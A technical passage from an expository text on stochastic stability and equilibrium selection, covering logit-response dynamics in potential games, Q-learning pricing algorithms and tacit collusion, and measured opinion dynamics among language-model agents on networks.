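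The most extreme case is easy to build with language models, since a designer can put one agent's messages in another's prompt and leave out the replies. Li and colleagues did this with two identical copies of GPT-2 for 200 rounds per run. At a temperature of 0.01, one category of output made up about 4% of rounds for an isolated copy and for the sender, but about 25% for the receiver. When the messages went the other way, the other copy changed, and when both copies received messages, both changed. Recorded output from a third copy had about the same effect as a live sender.

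The experiment shows that identical agents can influence each other unequally because of how they are connected. It did not include a loop test. A study of language models on a lattice offers only an indirect sign of irreversibility.

### Stochastic stability without detailed balance

Stochastic stability is defined for irreversible populations too, as long as there is enough noise for the population to get from any state to any other. But a modeller can no longer take the shortcut of comparing two states along a single path, because different paths give different ratios, and so has to take all the transitions into account. For ten agents with two options and no memory, this means solving equations for 1,024 states, which a computer does easily. If each agent keeps a record of five words, there are about 10<sup>15</sup> states.

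Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010), in *The logit-response dynamics*, extended the tree method to the logit rule with any pattern of revision. They define the waste of a transition as the total payoff that the revising agents give up by not choosing best replies to the previous state. A state is stochastically stable if some tree pointing to it has the smallest total waste of any tree.

In the matching game, when agents revise one at a time, leaving a mismatch has zero waste and leaving an agreement has a waste of 1. The minimum-waste tree has a total waste of 1 if it is rooted at an agreement and 2 if it is rooted at a mismatch, so only the agreements are stochastically stable. If the agents always revise together, a step between an agreement and a mismatch has a waste of 1 in either direction. The minimum-waste tree then has a total waste of 2 for each of the four states, so all of them are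 stochastically stable.

The same work showed that the logit rule is guaranteed to select the state with the highest potential only in exact potential games, the kind described so far. It can fail in weighted potential games, where a player's gain from switching actions equals the change in potential times a constant specific to that player. For example, suppose agent 1 earns 7 if both choose A and 2 if both choose B, agent 2 earns 1 and 2, and a mismatch pays nothing. With a weight of 3 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2, the potential is 7/3 at both-A and 2 at both-B. A mistake by agent 2 can move the population out of both-A and loses that agent only 1, while a mistake by either agent at both-B loses that agent 2. The population therefore spends nearly all its time at both-B when noise is low, although both-A has the higher potential.

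Even in exact potential games, the selection can fail if agents sometimes revise together. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2016), in *On the convergence of logit-response to (strict) Nash equilibria*, call the original result "knife-edge" for this reason. They also correct a theorem from their 2010 paper that stated convergence to equilibrium too generally. In the counterexample, two agents each earn 1 unless both choose B, in which case they earn nothing. When both choose A, neither loses by switching alone, so if they revise together, both may switch and earn nothing. If they revise together half the time and otherwise take turns, they both choose B 4.8% of the time even as the noise vanishes.

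The corrected theorem covers weakly acyclic games. If every agent sometimes revises alone, only strict equilibria can be stochastically stable under the logit rule, whatever other combinations of agents revise together. Young's three-option game is weakly acyclic, so occasional simultaneous revision cannot leave its players permanently mismatched when noise is low. The theorem does not determine which of the three conventions they reach.

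*Robust stochastic stability*, by Alós-Ferrer and Netzer, proves that the choice of the highest potential does not depend on the revision pattern in symmetric games, such as the stag hunt, with two options that each become more attractive as more agents choose them. The result excludes patterns in which nobody ever revises alone, such as the always-together pair. An experimenter who runs 20 hunters in irregular batches can therefore expect all-hare at very low noise, but needs a new calculation or a simulation to find the shares at any given β.

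Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2013), in *Dynamics in near-potential games*, show that games close to a potential game inherit many of its dynamic properties. Under the logit rule, the potential of the nearby potential game gives approximate long-run shares, and the stochastically stable states come close to maximising it.

### Changing the rule to keep the prediction

Designers of artificial agents can also choose the revision rule. *Revisiting log-linear learning* (Marden and Shamma, 2012) starts from the logit rule with one revision at a time, which engineers call log-linear learning. It examines how far a designer can relax the rule's assumptions while ensuring that every stochastically stable state maximises the potential. Its variants allow simultaneous updates, sets of available actions that change over time, and agents that know little about their payoffs.

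Shamma (2010), in *Learning Dynamics and Equilibrium Selection*, gives an example of what can go wrong when agents cannot make every move. Two agents receive the same payoff:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Down | 10 | −10 | −10 |

Down–Left has the highest potential. But suppose the column agent can move only one step at a time, like a robot in a corridor. Getting from Up–Right to Down–Left then requires a step to Middle, which wastes 9, and a step to Left, which wastes another 9 because Right was available and had a payoff 9 higher. The total waste is 18, compared with 10 for the way back, so the logit rule now selects Up–Right.

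A small change restores the original selection: the agent compares its current action with one randomly chosen alternative, rather than comparing all available actions. Moving from Middle to Left then has zero waste, because both yield 0 and Right is not part of the comparison. The path to Down–Left has a total waste of 9, which is less than the 10 for the path back. Shamma notes that the stationary distribution no longer has a known description under this rule, although the stochastically stable states are again the potential maximisers.

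Another variant is for agents that observe only their own action and payoff, not what the others did or what an untried action would have yielded. Each agent keeps a baseline action and remembers its payoff. It usually repeats the baseline but occasionally tries a random action, then uses a logit comparison of the two payoffs to decide whether to make the new action its baseline. Even with this limited information, potential maximisers are still the only stochastically stable states.

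## Pricing algorithms that learn by reinforcement

Most agents so far have known the payoffs of their game. A pricing algorithm usually does not know how much profit a price will bring, so it tries prices and keeps an estimate of what each one earns. Suppose two firms use such algorithms, and each charges a high or a low price in every round, with these profits:

| Your price | The rival charges high | The rival charges low |
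|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 0 |
| Low | 5 | 1 |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma. The low price earns a firm more whatever its rival does, but both firms earn more if both charge the high price than if both charge the low one. In a single round, the only equilibrium is for both to charge the low price. A shared high price can become a convention only if the firms meet repeatedly and undercutting leads to losses later.

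### One update of a Q-learner

In Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, the program stores a Q-value for each action, which estimates the total reward from taking that action now and the best-looking actions afterwards. After each round, it updates only the Q-value of the action it took:

new Q-value = old Q-value + α × (reward + δ × highest Q-value − old Q-value).

The learning rate, α, sets the size of the correction. The discount factor, δ, sets how much a reward in the next round counts compared with one now.

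Let α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9. A firm that has long shared the high price with its rival has a Q-value of 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 for that price. Suppose its Q-value for the low price is 25, and it tries the low price once while the rival charges high. The reward is 5, so the Q-value moves towards 5 + 0.9 × 40 = 41 and becomes 25 + 0.1 × 16 = 26.6. If the rival had also charged low, the reward would have been only 1, but the Q-value would still have risen, to 26.2, because the update includes the income the firm expects from going back to the high price.

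Designers add exploration so that the program does not miss better actions. In ε-greedy exploration, the program chooses a random action with fixed probability ε, which works like uniform mistakes. Logit exploration, also called Boltzmann exploration, applies the logit rule to the Q-values, so the program rarely tries actions with low estimates.

### Learned values as part of the state

Two firms that charge the same prices today can behave differently tomorrow if their Q-values differ, so the state of the Markov chain must include all the Q-values. The pricing game has a potential, which is 2 when both firms charge the low price, 1 when their prices differ and 0 when both charge the high price. If the firms knew the payoffs and took turns under the logit rule at β = 5, they would both charge the low price exp(10) (about 22,000) times as often as they both charged the high price. This calculation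 does not apply to Q-learners, because their choices depend on estimates that may be out of date.

The simplest case has a learning rate of one and a discount factor of zero. Waltman and Kaymak studied it in 2007, according to Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*. Each Q-value is then the profit from the last time the firm charged that price. Without exploration, our two firms can settle in two states:

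- **Both high:** each firm last earned 4 from the high price and 1 from the low price.
- **Both low:** each firm last earned 0 from the high price and 1 from the low price.

One exploration is enough to end the high price. The firm that tries the low price earns 5, while its rival earns 0 and switches to the low price. Within three more rounds, each firm's most recent payoff from the high price is 0, so both stay at the low price. To leave it, both firms must try the high price in the same round, since a firm that tries it alone earns 0.

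| Exploration | Cost of leaving both-high | Cost of leaving both-low | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chance | 1 exploration | 2 explorations | low |
| Logit | 4 − 1 = 3 | 2 × (1 − 0) = 2 | high |

If each firm has a 1% chance of trying the other price, both charge the low price about 200 times as often as both charge the high price, but with logit exploration at β = 5, both charge the high price about 70 times as often as both charge the low price. When both charge the high price, each firm's estimate of the profit from the low price is still low, because its rival was also charging the low price the last time the firm tried it. A logit explorer therefore seldom tries the low price again and seldom learns that undercutting now pays 5.

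Logit exploration can also favour the low price. If each firm earned 2 when both charged low, leaving both-high would cost 2 and leaving both-low would cost 4, so the low price would be selected.

*Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2024) extends the analysis to any learning rate. The agents do not remember past prices, their discount factor is zero, and their exploration fades to zero after they have sufficiently explored their options. With a fixed chance of exploration, the agents learn to defect, which here means setting the low price. Under logit exploration, the learning rate and the payoffs together determine whether they learn to cooperate or defect. In the running example, when both firms try the high price in the same round, its Q-value rises from 0 to 4α, which exceeds the low price's value of 1 only if the learning rate α is above 1/4.

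Learned values also fluctuate because agents see only a sample of outcomes. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a Q-learner that plays a stag hunt against a copy of itself and updates from batches of rounds. Switches between the two conventions become exponentially rarer as batch size grows. If exploration is rare and cooperation is risk-dominant, the learner spends more time cooperating than defecting. This result doesn't apply to our running stag hunt example, where hare is risk-dominant.

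### Why high prices can last under a fixed chance of exploration

Xu and Zhao prove that a fixed chance of exploration also selects the competitive outcome in a wider class of games, with many prices and a positive discount factor. In these games, two firms without memory compete, and the firm with the lower price wins all the customers. If exploration stops, the firms can get stuck at any common price. If exploration is rare but never stops, only the state in which both charge the lowest price is stochastically stable, because leaving it takes at least two explorations, while one is enough to leave any other resting state.

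Prices often fall very slowly. When one firm undercuts, the other loses its customers and undercuts in turn. But earlier exploration may have inflated the Q-values of low prices, as in the example where a bad trial raised the estimate from 25 to 26.2. A firm that wins the market at a very low price then earns less than the price's Q-value implies, so the Q-value falls and both firms may return to higher prices. Each cycle removes some of the inflation, but further exploration of unprofitable prices restores it.

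Xu and Zhao model the process as a random walk towards the lowest price. The expected time to reach that price grows about linearly with the distance if the steps tend to go forwards, and exponentially if they tend to go backwards. A higher discount factor lengthens the walk and makes backward steps more likely. In simulations with 100 prices, convergence was much faster when at least one firm explored only profitable prices or did not explore at all. This could explain why prices fall when a new firm enters a market where the existing firm's algorithm has already stopped exploring.

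A designer can also avoid the problem by having the algorithm update every price's Q-value after each round, using the profit that price would have earned against the rival's actual price. In these games, the firms then reach the lowest price from any starting point, even without exploration.

### Algorithms that remember past prices

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and co-authors gave Q-learners a memory of past prices. The algorithms learned to sustain high prices with strategies that punished undercutting. This finding drew wide attention to the risk that algorithms could collude without being told to. Exploration faded over time in these simulations, and critics later argued that this might have produced the apparent punishments.

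*Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) keeps exploration constant, as a firm might in a market where demand changes. It measures the share of time the algorithms spend cooperating rather than whether they converge. Each agent remembers the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, so it has separate Q-values for each of the four possible outcomes.

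The main cooperative strategy is called win-stay, lose-shift. In the pricing game, a firm using it charges the high price if the two prices matched in the last round and the low price if they differed. After an undercut, both firms charge the low price for one round and then return to the high price. The main rival strategy is to always charge the low price.

To predict which strategy dominates, Meylahn and Schäfer look for each one's weakest point, the remembered outcome in which the Q-values of the two actions are closest. A small random change is most likely to reverse the agent's choice there. They predict that the strategy with the larger gap at its weakest point will dominate. For our pricing game, their formula gives these thresholds:

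| Chance of a random choice (ε) | Discount factor needed for cooperation to dominate |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | above 0.67 |
| 10% | above 0.85 |
| 20% | none is high enough |

The rule compares gaps but not the size of the fluctuations, and the researchers present it as a heuristic. It still predicted well across 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings. Its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, was between 0.85 and 0.95, while always giving the same answer would score at most 0.5. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) also found that exploration can prevent cooperation. In its experiments, agents that played against themselves never learned to cooperate at ε = 0.2. They learned to cooperate more often when they explored less and learned more slowly.

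### Agents that explore less when they do well

Bergin and Lipman suggested that satisfied agents might experiment less. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, build this idea into a learning rule. Each agent has a belief about how the others act in every situation, and its policy is a logit response to that belief. A state of the learning process consists of all the agents' beliefs and the policies that follow from them. Learning proceeds in long blocks of rounds called epochs:

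1. The agents play with fixed policies and record what they observe.
2. At the end of the epoch, each agent may test whether its belief fits the others' behaviour.
3. If the belief fails the test, the agent draws a new one at random. If it passes, the agent still draws a new one with probability ξ<sup>f(V)</sup>, where ξ is a small number, V is the discounted payoff the agent expects, and f is an increasing function that the designer chooses.
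4. The agent adopts the logit response to its current belief.

Their main theorem rests on six assumptions:

- Payoffs and transitions between situations change smoothly with the other agents' policies.
- The agents respond almost optimally, test their beliefs with a small tolerance, and choose from a fine enough grid of beliefs.
- Play can reach every situation in the game from every other.
- What an agent observes is enough to tell different policies of the others apart.
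- One agent can always adopt a belief whose response would make every agent's belief fail the test.
- Wrong test results are much rarer than exploration.

Under these assumptions, the stochastically stable states are approximate equilibria. If all agents use the same f, these states maximise the lowest payoff that any agent expects. The agent with the lowest f(V) is the most likely to explore, so its f(V) is the resistance to leaving the state. Once it explores, everyone's beliefs can fail, and the process can move to any other state. In the tree method, every state except the target needs one such exit, so the total resistance is lowest when the target is the state with the highest resistance.

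Suppose a game has two equilibria. Agents 1 and 2 expect payoffs of 10 and 4 in equilibrium A, and 6 and 5 in equilibrium B.

| Exploration design | Lowest f(V) in A | Lowest f(V) in B | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(V) = V for both | 4 | 5 | B |
| f(V) = V/2 for agent 1, V for agent 2 | 4 | 3 | A |

With the same f for both agents, the process selects B, although A has the higher total payoff. Halving f for agent 1 makes that agent more likely to explore at any given payoff, and the process then selects A, where agent 1 earns more. If one agent's f(V) is the lowest in every candidate state, the process selects the state where that agent earns the most, whatever the others earn. A firm could therefore gain from an algorithm that is more likely to explore at any given payoff, as long as its rivals do not change theirs.

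Wang and Wu apply the theorem to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce and remember a fixed number of past rounds. If the firms are patient enough, remember enough rounds and observe each other accurately enough, some settings of the learning rule make every stochastically stable outcome collusive. In these outcomes, even the least profitable firm earns more than the lowest profit in the one-round equilibrium. If the firms are identical, each firm's profit can come arbitrarily close to an equal share of the monopoly profit. Longer memory never lowers the agents' smallest expected payoff in the selected states.

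### Learning rules for games with several stages

*Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) adapts selection rules to games in which agents' current actions affect the situations they face later. It uses an algorithm with two parts. A critic estimates the long-term value of every combination of actions in each situation, and an actor treats these values as the payoffs of a one-round game. If the actor uses the logit rule with one revision at a time, and the game has a suitable potential across its stages, the selected policies maximise that potential.

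Other actor rules select the highest total payoff. In one, each agent is either content or discontent. A content agent nearly always repeats its action, while a discontent agent picks one at random. When its situation changes, an agent becomes content with probability ε<sup>1 − reward</sup>, where rewards are scaled from 0 to 1. In our pricing game with ε = 1%, this probability is 40% when both firms charge the high price and 2.5% when both charge the low price. The rule selects the high price, which gives the highest total profit, even though either firm could earn more by undercutting the other. An outcome that is efficient for the agents can therefore be bad for their customers.

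*Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams* (2023) also applies the logit rule to learned values. In one variant, agents estimate values from the combinations of actions they play most often, which limits the effect of exploration on the estimates.

### Limited training and changing markets

A firm trains its algorithm for a limited number of rounds, in a market that may change. In the example with equilibria A and B, if ξ is 1% and both agents use f(V) = V, the chance of leaving A is on the order of one in 100 million per epoch. If the agents reach A first, they will probably still be there when demand or costs change, even though the theorem selects B. A smaller ξ would make exits even rarer. It would also require longer epochs, because the tests would have to be more accurate.

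The method also requires a lot of information. Wang and Wu's agents need a model of the game and have to start and end their epochs together. Two firms with five output levels each and a memory of five rounds already face about 10 million possible histories, and each firm needs a belief about its rival for every one.

Even with constant exploration, the long-run shares may not appear within a practical time. Meylahn and Schäfer ran each simulation for 200 million rounds, which would take 380 years at one price change per minute. Runs with low learning and exploration rates still depended on their starting points, so they tested their prediction only with both rates at 10% or more.

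Predictions also depend on which quantity a theorem sends to zero. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) let the learning rate approach zero and predict that less exploration leads to more cooperation. Xu and Zhao tested this prediction with a learning rate of 0.05. When they cut exploration from 10% to 0.001%, cooperation fell in games where undercutting had a clear advantage. A forecast for a real pricing system therefore needs the system's actual learning rate, form of exploration and training time. Meylahn and Schäfer argue that, for regulators, the share of time spent at high prices matters as well as the price level, because customers pay more for as long as those prices last.

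## Language models shown what others chose

The language-model agents in this section receive no payoffs, unlike pricing algorithms, which learn from the profits their choices bring. Each agent reads what the others chose, and how it responds depends on its training and the wording of the prompt. Without payoffs, researchers can't derive the agents' response curve, so they have to measure it.

A response curve is logit-like if the logarithm of the odds that an agent picks an option rises in a straight line as more of the others hold it. The slope of the line, called the coupling, measures how much weight the agent gives to others' choices. The field is the agent's own leaning towards one option when the others are evenly split. Three studies have fitted such lines and reached different conclusions about whether the coupling or the field matters more. Much of the disagreement comes from the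 options the agents had to choose between.

### Groups in which everyone sees everyone

In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (2025, first released in 2024), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave agents a choice between two meaningless labels, *k* and *z*. At each step, one randomly chosen agent read a list of all the other agents, under random names, with the label each currently supported. It then replied with the label it wanted to support. The agent was not shown its own current label and remembered nothing from earlier steps.

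Let *m* be the share of agents on the first label minus the share on the second, so that *m* runs from −1 to 1. With groups of 50, the curves of nine out of ten models were close to

P(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh(β*m*)],

where P(*m*) is the probability of picking the first label. This is the logit rule in another notation. The right-hand side equals 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−2β*m*)], which is how an agent with precision β would choose if it earned 1 for matching a random partner and lost 1 for differing. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which leaned slightly against the majority when the majority was small.

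The models differed widely in β. In 20 runs with 50 agents and about ten revisions each, groups of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents always became unanimous, and groups of Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did. For most models, β fell as the group grew.

When asked for the more frequent letter in a string of 501 letters, nearly balanced between *k* and *z*, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75%. Poor counting therefore does not explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo did not follow the majority when asked which opinion to support. The wording of that question also affected the results. With two of five versions of the prompt, Llama 3 70B produced a curve far from the tanh shape, so a fitted β describes a model together with a prompt.

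### Two thresholds for agreement

At β = 1, an agent that sees that 60% of the others chose one label picks that label about 60% of the time, so a small majority tends to stay the same size. At β = 2, the agent picks it 69% of the time, so the majority grows. Below β = 1, majorities shrink and the group fluctuates around an even split.

Above β = 1, a large group settles where the majority reproduces itself, at the solution of *m* = tanh(β*m*). At β = 1.5, the majority is 93%, so in a group of 50, three or four agents dissent at any time, though not always the same ones.

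The second threshold determines whether the group reaches unanimity without a rare run of luck. De Marzo and colleagues derive it by comparing the resting point's distance from full agreement, about 2 exp(−2β), with the size of typical fluctuations around that point, √(2/*N*) × exp(−β). The two are equal when β is roughly ½ log *N*, using the natural logarithm. Above this value, ordinary fluctuations carry the group to unanimity in a time that grows only like log *N*. Below it, the time to unanimity grows exponentially with *N*.

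The adopter-count formula leads to the same threshold. When all others agree, a revising agent's odds of dissenting are exp(−2β), and any of the *N* agents can be the dissenter. In the long run, the group therefore spends *N* × exp(−2β) times as long with one dissenter as it spends unanimous. The two shares are equal at exactly β = ½ log *N*. For 50 agents, the formula gives these long-run values:

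| Precision (β) | Majority at the resting point | Time spent unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no lasting majority | under 0.01% |
| 1.5 | 93% | 5% |
| 1.96 (½ log 50) | 98% | 34% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 88% |

Because β falls with group size while ½ log *N* rises, the two are equal at a critical size for each model. In larger groups, reaching unanimity takes impractically long.

| Model | Critical group size | β at that size |
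|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000 | not reached |

These figures are out of date, since the models are from 2023 and 2024. Among these models, the critical size rose roughly exponentially with the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The researchers compared the critical size with the limit of about 200 that anthropologists propose for informal human groups. The evidence is weakest for the largest groups, because the researchers used only one run to check directly how long 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents take to agree.

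All these simulations stop when all agents choose the same label, so they don't measure how often a group would later switch. At β = 2, a group of 50 would take roughly 200 million revisions per agent, on average, to switch from one shared label to the other.

### Shuffled labels and the missing favourite

Most of the models preferred one label to the other. The preference was strong for "yes" over "no" and mild for *k* over *z*. To remove this bias, De Marzo and colleagues randomly reassigned the two labels at every step of a run, so each opinion was equally likely to appear as *k* or *z*.

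Shuffling makes the response curve symmetric, so an agent is as likely to join a 70% majority for the first opinion as a 70% majority for the second. In the adopter-count formula, the odds at each count cancel against the odds at the mirror-image count, and the ratio between the two states of full agreement is exactly one. Both conventions are therefore stochastically stable, and which one a group reaches first depends on chance.

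Without shuffling, even a slight leaning toward one option would have determined which convention was more common in the long run. Suppose an agent picks *k* 51% of the time when the others are evenly split, and this leaning adds the same amount to its log-odds of picking *k* however many of the others chose it. With 50 agents, all of them choosing *k* is about 7 times as common in the long run as all of them choosing *z*. With 1,000 agents, it is more than 10<sup>17</sup> times as common.

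Shuffling the labels is less reliable when an agent strongly prefers one of them, as happened with "yes" and "no". An agent that always says "yes" appears to choose between the opinions at random, because "yes" stands for each opinion half the time. With these labels, the shuffled curve lost its tanh shape and did not approach 100% even when everyone else agreed. Shuffling also removes the effect of label preference, which matters outside the laboratory, where labels usually keep their meaning from one message to the next.

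### Yes and no on a lattice

De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, kept the words "yes" and "no" and measured the leaning instead of removing it. The agents sit on a square grid whose opposite edges join, so each has four neighbours. At each step, one randomly chosen agent reads its neighbours' states and answers which state it would like to have. The study used three small open models, grids of 10 × 10 to 35 × 35 agents, and about a billion model calls.

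Let *k* now be the number of "yes" neighbours minus the number of "no" neighbours, from −4 to 4. De Nobili fitted

log-odds of "yes" = 2 × (field + coupling × *k*).

In physics, this is the update rule of the Ising model, a standard model of magnets in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours and with an outside field.

At the lowest sampling temperature, llama3.1:8b had a field of about 2.8 and a coupling of about 0.35. These values give the following probabilities:

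| "Yes" neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of saying "yes" | 94.3% | 98.5% | 99.6% | 99.91% | 99.98% |

An agent with four "no" neighbours still says "yes" 94% of the time. If the whole grid started on "no", nearly every agent would switch to "yes" at its first revision. All-"no" is therefore not a convention, so there is no need to ask which convention wins in the long run. With this field, "no" could sustain itself only if the coupling exceeded 0.7.

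The large field separates this population from groups choosing between *k* and *z*. The coupling is not unusually weak, since going from four "no" neighbours to four "yes" neighbours changes the log-odds by 5.6, as much as a complete reversal of opinion does in a fully visible group with β = 1.4.

The other two models depended even less on their neighbours. For phi4-mini, the coupling was close to zero at every temperature, and the field fell from about 2.7 to almost zero as the temperature rose to 0.3. For mistral:7b at a temperature of 0.4, the field was about 1.3 and the coupling was uncertain, between 0.1 and 0.2. With these values, an agent with four "no" neighbours would still say "yes" between 73% and 86% of the time.

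To confirm that the word was responsible, De Nobili swapped "yes" and "no" in half of the runs. Populations of llama3.1:8b and phi4-mini then settled in roughly the mirror image of their usual state, so they were following the word. De Nobili concludes that agreement among such agents is one model's opinion repeated many times and is no stronger evidence than a single answer.

Aggregate behaviour alone could have suggested that phi4-mini's agents responded to one another. Physicists identify a type of phase transition partly by how quickly the peak in a system's fluctuations grows as the system gets larger. The exponent for this growth is 1.75 in the Ising model on a two-dimensional grid, and it was also 1.75 for phi4-mini, with an error of 0.13. But the Ising transition requires units to respond to one another, and phi4-mini's agents barely did. De Nobili attributes the match to coincidence,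 because phi4-mini's field happens to fade over a narrow range of temperatures. The exponents of the other two models were 1.02 and 2.01.

### Odd and even grids

In exploratory runs, grids with an odd number of agents per side gave different exponents from grids with an even number, most clearly for llama3.1:8b. De Nobili reads this as a sign of irreversibility, and argues that the peak in fluctuations should grow steadily with size in a system in balance, whether the side is odd or even. If probability circulates around loops of states, the circulation can depend on the grid's shape. The main results use only even grids.

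A reversible process could also explain this. An even grid can be coloured like a chessboard, so that every neighbour has the opposite colour, but on an odd grid with joined edges some neighbours must share a colour. Whether the grid is odd or even therefore matters for agents that sometimes prefer to disagree with their neighbours, whether or not their transitions are in balance. The fitted coupling for llama3.1:8b is positive at low temperature, which counts against this explanation there, but a single average slope could hide some disagreement. De Nobili leaves a loop test to future work.

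The fitted line offers an easier check for reversibility. On a grid, unlike in a group where everyone sees everyone, reversibility depends on the shape of the response curve. Agents that respond only to how many neighbours say "yes" pass the pairwise test only if their log-odds form a straight line when plotted against that number, so a visible bend would be evidence of irreversibility.

The order in which the prompt lists the neighbours could also make their influence on each other unequal. If agents pay most attention to the first neighbour listed, and the list always starts with the one above, then each agent influences the agent below it more than the agent below influences it. An experimenter could test whether order matters by presenting the same neighbours in different orders.

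### Friends, opponents and arguments

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 10,000 communities in which agents exchange arguments as well as votes. Most communities have 32 agents. Each agent has its own persona and chooses between two answers to a question, which is either a competition mathematics problem or a political statement. For mathematics, the persona is a worked solution to some other problem. The agents answer without working anything out.

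A fixed network determines who hears from whom, and each link is either friendly or unfriendly. In every round:

1. Each agent receives its neighbours' latest messages in two groups, one from sources it tends to agree with and one from sources it tends to disagree with.
2. The software draws five votes from the agent and takes the majority as its opinion.
3. The agent writes two sentences in favour of that opinion, which go to its neighbours.

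All agents do this at the same time, for eight rounds. They keep no memory of earlier rounds.

A single coupling predicted these communities poorly, and for some models little better than chance. El and colleagues therefore fitted three couplings, one for having a link at all, one for friendly links and one for unfriendly links. They also estimate a field for each agent from the text of its persona and the question. Adding the couplings gives the total weight an agent places on each kind of neighbour.

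| Model | Friendly, maths | Unfriendly, maths | Friendly, politics | Unfriendly, politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.03 | 0.18 | 3.00 | −0.47 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 1.25 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.91 | 0.51 | 1.76 | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.94 | 0.36 | 2.34 | 0.32 |

A positive weight means the agent moves towards its neighbour's opinion. In six of the eight cases, agents moved towards the opinions of sources they supposedly tend to disagree with. Only GPT-4o-mini, on political statements, clearly moved away. Two camps last only if they strongly repel each other or if each leans strongly towards its own side, so these weights help explain why agreement became more common over the rounds.

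Coupling seems to matter far more here than on De Nobili's grids, but the choice of questions contributed to that. Before the experiment, El and colleagues asked each agent every candidate question eight times and kept the questions with the most varied answers, because interaction would have no effect on agents that always give the same answer. This removed the questions with the strongest fields. The two studies are therefore compatible, since social influence can dominate when a model has no firm view but can be overwhelmed by a firm one.

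### How well the fitted rule predicts

Most agents keep their opinion from one round to the next, so a rule that always predicts "no change" would look accurate. El and colleagues correct for this by sorting the observed transitions into four groups, according to whether the opinion changed and which opinion resulted, and averaging the accuracy over the groups. Always predicting "no change" then scores 50% on single-round predictions. The longer predictions start from the opening opinions alone and run for all eight rounds.

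| Test on held-out questions | One round ahead | From the opening opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 32 agents, four models | 75–86% | 61–77% |
| GPT-4o-mini, new types of network | 85–98% | 60–89% |
| 64 agents, political statements | 82% | 70% |
| 64 agents, mathematics | 80% | 67% |

Each community of 64 had 32 agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the rule worked about equally well for both models. So a rule of this form is useful beyond small models and uniform populations.

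The rule's longer predictions are less impressive than its single-step ones. For Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, it scored 63%, compared with 61% for a simpler rule that ignores the network and draws every agent towards the average opinion. Chance limits any forecast of these runs, because repeated runs with the same personas, network and question often went differently. For instance, a community might keep its first majority in one run and overturn it in the next.

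The fitted rule is better at predicting how often each outcome occurs. After eight rounds, the shares it predicted for persistent majorities, overturned majorities and other outcomes differed from the actual shares by about three percentage points on average for mathematics and five for politics. It overstated how often individual agents switched back and forth, but these errors largely cancelled out within groups.

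Eight rounds are still far too few to reveal long-run shares. Simultaneous revision is a further problem, because mismatched agents can keep swapping opinions. In most settings, agents that switched sides more than twice were the second most common type, after those that never switched. El and colleagues also ran GPT-4o-mini communities in which each agent reconsidered at random times, on average once every two rounds. In these communities, a continuous-time version of the rule predicted 79–80% of opinions correctly for politics and 65–66% for mathematics. These are plain accuracies, so they cannot be compared with the figures in the table.

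### Correct answers as a field

Communities moved from a wrong majority to a correct one more often than the reverse. To explain this, El and colleagues let the strength of a neighbour's influence depend on whether its current answer was correct. In all four models, friendly neighbours drew agents towards their answer more strongly when it was correct, and unfriendly neighbours drove agents away from their answer more strongly when it was wrong.

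A correct agent influences a wrong neighbour more strongly than the wrong neighbour influences it. With only two opinions, this difference amounts to a field, so it does not rule out a potential. Unequal influence can otherwise make transitions irreversible, in which case no potential exists.

Write *s* = 1 for a correct neighbour and *s* = −1 for a wrong one. Suppose a correct neighbour adds 1.2 to an agent's log-odds of answering correctly, and a wrong neighbour subtracts 1.0. Both cases fit one formula:

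contribution = 0.1 + 1.1 × *s*.

For *s* = 1 this gives 1.2, and for *s* = −1 it gives −1.0. The coupling is 1.1 in both directions along the link. The remaining 0.1 does not depend on the neighbour's opinion, so it adds to the agent's field. For any strengths *a* and *b*, the coupling is (*a* + *b*) ÷ 2 and the field is (*a* − *b*) ÷ 2. In the fit for GPT-4o-mini, a correct friendly neighbour has a weight of 3.22 and a wrong one 2.91, so each friendly neighbour contributes a coupling of about 3.07 and a field of about 0.16.

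If every link has the same coupling in both directions, the rule has a potential, with one term for each link and one for each agent's total field. When agents revise one at a time, this potential determines the long-run shares, as before. Suppose 32 agents each have four friendly neighbours, the strengths are 1.2 and 1.0, and no agent has a leaning of its own. In the long run, full agreement on the correct answer is then exp(32 × 4 × 0.1), or about 360,000, times as common as full agreement on the wrong one.

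Agreement on the wrong answer is still a convention in this example, because an agent whose four neighbours are all wrong answers correctly only 1.8% of the time. A community that starts with every agent wrong would probably stay that way through eight rounds, even though the correct answer dominates in the long run. The improvement that El and colleagues observed comes from communities that had not yet settled on an answer, where a modest field can quickly shift agents towards the correct one.

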